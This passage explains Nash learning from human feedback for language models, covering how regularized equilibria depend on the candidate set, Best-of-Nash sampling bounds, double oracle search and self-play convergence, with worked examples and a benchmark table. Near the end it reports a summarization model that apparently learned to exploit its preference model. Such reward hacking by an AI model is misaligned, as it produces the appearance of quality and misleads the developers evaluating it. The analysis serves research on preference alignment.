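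When there are several exact winners, the penalty also determines which one the equilibrium policy π approaches. With the penalty included, π scores at least 1/2 against every opponent. If the opponent is an exact winner w, then P(π ≻ w) is at most 1/2, so KL(π, π_ref) cannot exceed KL(w, π_ref). As τ shrinks to zero, π therefore approaches the exact winner closest to the reference policy.

By the same inequality, π wins against a single response y with probability at least 1/2 − τ log(1/π_ref(y)). With τ = 0.008, this bound is 39 percent for a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. If the reference probability is below about 10^−27, as it is for most long texts, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

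The candidate set matters less when preferences come close to ranking responses on a single scale. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that if the payoff for y against y′ is a sum f(y) + g(y′), regularized NLHF gives the same policy as RLHF with reward f. The ratio of two responses' probabilities then doesn't depend on the other candidates. They measure how far the payoffs are from this case by the smallest δ such that some sum of this form is within δ of every payoff.

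If the payoffs are win probabilities, the difference between two win rates is within 2δ of f(a) − f(b), so changing the candidate set shifts the log-ratio by at most 4δ/τ. The constant 1/2 is within 1/2 of every win probability, so δ = 1/2 always works and gives the general limit of 2/τ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, δ is not zero, but Koriyama and Liang show that it shrinks with the cube of the reward differences, so it is very small when rewards are close.

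### Stopping before the equilibrium

The results above describe the equilibrium, which training may not reach. Koriyama and Liang study an iteration that starts from the reference policy and makes each new policy the best reply to the last. The first round gives each response the weight π_ref(y) e^(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ). This is RLHF whose reward is the average win rate against the reference policy, in other words a Borda count.

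A developer who stops after the first round gets a policy that depends on the candidate set in the way the Borda count does. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.01, the first-round policy answers red 99.9 percent of the time, while the equilibrium policy answers blue more than 99.9 percent of the time. If green is removed, both policies choose blue.

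Koriyama and Liang prove that when δ is small relative to τ, two rounds capture most of the effect of non-transitive preferences. With strong cycles and a weak penalty, repeated best replies may not converge.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, takes smaller steps, each of which improves the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, and the bound is weak when τ is small. With τ = 0.008 and the 10,000 steps of their experiments, the bound is 12.5, which two policies with almost nothing in common could satisfy. If two models trained on different candidate sets disagree, incomplete training may be part of the reason.

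### When the model cannot represent the winner

A neural network can't set the probability of every text separately, so training can at best find a winner relative to the policies the network can represent.

Munos and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can differ. People prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability 9/10 and to y₃ with probability 9/11, and they prefer y₃ to y₁ with probability 2/3, so y₂ is the Condorcet winner. But if the model can only represent policies that produce y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂, the best of these always produces y₃, because y₃ wins 50 times out of 99 against the policy that produces y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ otherwise.

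In this restricted class, removing an unused response can change the winner. Suppose the winner gives y₁ probability zero, and then a filter blocks y₁ and the developer rescales the rest. The model can now produce any mixture of y₂ and y₃, including y₂ alone, and the new winner is y₂ alone. This doesn't contradict contraction consistency, which applies only when every option in the smaller set was also available in the larger one, because y₂ alone became available only when y₁ was blocked.

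### Computing the winner from a sample

Hosseini and colleagues choose among a model's answers when a user sends a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm samples N responses from the reference policy, compares every pair using a preference model, solves a linear program for the von Neumann winner among the N responses, and draws the answer from that lottery. With N = 64, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

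They prove a bound on the duality gap, measured against all responses and not only the sampled ones:

duality gap ≤ 3εC, if N ≥ 4C log(2/ε).

ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs drawn from the reference policy. C measures how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. It is the largest value, over all policies π, of

Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

C is one over the reference probability of the rarest response. Replacing every π_ref(y) in the sum with the smallest one cannot make the sum smaller. Since the squares of the policy's probabilities add up to at most 1, the sum is at most one over that smallest reference probability. A policy that always gives the rarest response reaches this value.

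The bound is therefore useful only for very small sets of responses. If the reference policy chooses among 100 responses with equal probability, C is 100. A duality gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/300, and it then requires more than 2,500 samples from a pool of 100 responses. With N = 64 and ε = 0.01, the theorem covers at most three distinct responses. If a response has 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with probability 1/2, C is at least 2^100.

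Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their example, y₁ narrowly beats every other response under the preference model, but in truth y₂ may narrowly beat y₁. An algorithm with access only to the preference model can't determine whether y₂ beats y₁. If it does, every exact winner gives y₁ probability zero, while the winner under the preference model gives y₁ probability one.

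### What a sample can guarantee

The earlier support-size estimate gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't involve C. If the winner on N + 1 sampled responses is unique and uses k of them on average, a fresh sample beats the winner of the first N with probability at most k/(N + 1). With N = 64 and a Condorcet winner every time, k = 1 and the bound is 1/65, or about 1.5 percent. Responses that beat the winner may still exist, but the reference policy seldom produces them. The guarantee applies to the preference model's judgments and doesn't account for errors in them.

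Hosseini and colleagues tested samples of 64 real responses to a single prompt. In 73.8 percent of the samples, the response with the highest Borda count was also a Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner used only that response and k was 1. If the winner used three responses in each of the other samples, the average k would be 1.5, and the last of the 64 responses would change the winner about 2.4 percent of the time. The true average could be higher, because they don't report k for samples without a Condorcet winner. A single preference model made all the judgments, and it may produce fewer cycles than a varied group of people would.

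Adding a rare response also has little effect on the answers users see. Suppose a change to the reference policy gives a new response probability m and scales down the rest. With N samples, the new response appears in the candidate set with probability at most Nm. When it doesn't appear, the computation is the same as before, so the average distribution of answers changes by at most Nm. For m = 1/10,000 and N = 64, that is 0.64 percent, even if the new response beats everything else. By the same argument, Best-of-Nash rarely returns an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

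### How well Best-of-Nash performed

Hosseini and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). The reference policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with N = 64. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with one from the dataset, in both orders. The table gives win rates, counting each draw as half a win.

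| Method | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Highest Borda count | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

Choosing among samples clearly helped, but picking the one with the highest Borda count did almost as well as picking the von Neumann winner, mainly because the two methods usually picked the same response. With 100 prompts per dataset, the remaining differences of one to three points could be due to chance.

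These results don't test the bound, because the duality gap depends on the strongest possible rival and the experiment used one fixed answer per prompt. We could also infer little from a small gap about how far the winner moves. If two lotteries each have a gap of at most g, neither beats the other with probability above (1 + g)/2, but they may have no response in common. Two samples of 64 long texts will rarely share a text, so running Best-of-Nash again usually gives a different lottery, even when both lotteries are nearly unbeaten.

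Hosseini and colleagues also propose Nash Mirror Descent, a faster algorithm that replaces the linear program with repeated small updates. It starts with equal probabilities on the sampled responses, and each update multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its win rate, so every sampled response keeps some probability. The algorithm's win rates were within about two points of Best-of-Nash's on all three datasets.

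### Searching for responses that beat the winner

The double oracle algorithm, a standard method for zero-sum games that are too large to write out, builds the candidate set as it goes:

1. Compute the von Neumann winner p on a small set of responses.
2. Search all possible responses for the one with the largest expected margin over p.
3. If that margin is positive, add the response and compute the winner again. If not, stop.

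No response already in the table beats p, so each round adds a new one, and with finitely many responses the loop must stop. When it stops, no response beats p, so p is a von Neumann winner on the full set, including responses that were never added to the table.

Take the responses c, d, e and x from the earlier example. c beats d and e by 10, d beats e by 30, e beats x by 30, and x beats c by 50 and d by 30. Starting from c alone, the loop runs as follows:

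| Candidate set | Winner | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| c | c | x, by 50 |
| c, x | x | e, by 30 |
| c, x, e | 1/3 c + 1/9 x + 5/9 e | d, by 10 |
| c, x, e, d | 1/3 x + 1/3 e + 1/3 d | none |

The probability of c goes from 1 to 0, up to 1/3, and back to 0. An intermediate winner is therefore a poor guide to which responses the final one will use. Still, if the developer stops after the third round, nothing can beat the current lottery by more than 10.

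A preference model makes it easy to add a response because the old comparisons remain valid. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model depends on the responses used to fit it, so a developer has to refit it as the responses change.

### What happens if old responses are discarded

To save memory, a developer might keep only the responses that the current winner uses. In the budget example, the loop then never ends. C beats A, so C becomes the winner and the loop discards A. Then B beats and replaces C, A beats and replaces B, and the cycle starts again. If the loop keeps every response, it reaches the exact winner as soon as A, B and C are all in the set, and D never enters.

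Averaging over the cycle doesn't solve the problem. The equal mixture of A, B and C loses to A by 10, because the exact winner gives C four times the weight of A or B.

A safer rule is to discard unused responses only when the strongest rival's margin over the winner reaches a new low. Between new lows the candidate set only grows, so the loop either reaches another new low or finishes. Finitely many responses can form only finitely many candidate sets, so if the program always returns the same winner for the same set, the number of new lows is also finite.

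Fictitious play, an older method, keeps every past policy and trains each new one against their equal mixture. Munos and colleagues note that this mixture converges to the equilibrium, but storing many large language models and sampling from all of them takes a lot of memory and computation. Policy-space response oracles, a descendant of double oracle, needs similar resources because each addition is a whole trained policy.

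Self-play keeps only the current policy and improves it against itself. Each update is small, so the policy changes less abruptly than when A is replaced with C, but it can still circle around the equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that a simple form of self-play converges to the regularized winner if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. Below that threshold, training may be unstable.

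The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies. The first penalty, for moving away from the reference policy, determines the target, and the second only stabilises training. The full version of the method, which solves each intermediate game almost exactly, converges for any positive strength of the first penalty, so its target does not depend on which responses the policy favoured during training.

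### How far to trust the search

A developer can't check every text a language model could produce, so failing to find a rival that beats the current winner doesn't prove that none exists. If 300 fresh samples from the reference policy all fail to beat the winner, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such samples would beat it. There could still be a strong rival that the reference policy rarely produces.

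Sampling from the trained winner instead can be even less informative. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that NLHF can produce an almost deterministic policy, so extra samples add nothing. If 51 percent of people prefer y to z, a hundred samples from the exact winner will all be y.

A rival found by search may win only because the preference model is wrong about it. When Munos and colleagues trained a summarization model only to beat the reference policy, it won 94 percent of the time according to PaLM 2, a larger judge model, but lost to the RLHF model 85 percent of the time. They suggest that it had learned to exploit the preference model. A double oracle loop would add a response that does this to the candidate set, where it could displace good ones. The error ε in the Best-of-Nash bound doesn't measure this risk, because it is an average over ordinary samples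 and a search looks for unusual ones.

The same experiment shows that the winner can depend on which policies a developer trains. Munos and colleagues compared 14 models with one another. The Nash-MD model whose opponent had a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat all 13 others, so it is the von Neumann winner among the 14. Without that model, the winner would be the one with a weight of 0.375, which the 0.125 model beats only 53 percent of the time.
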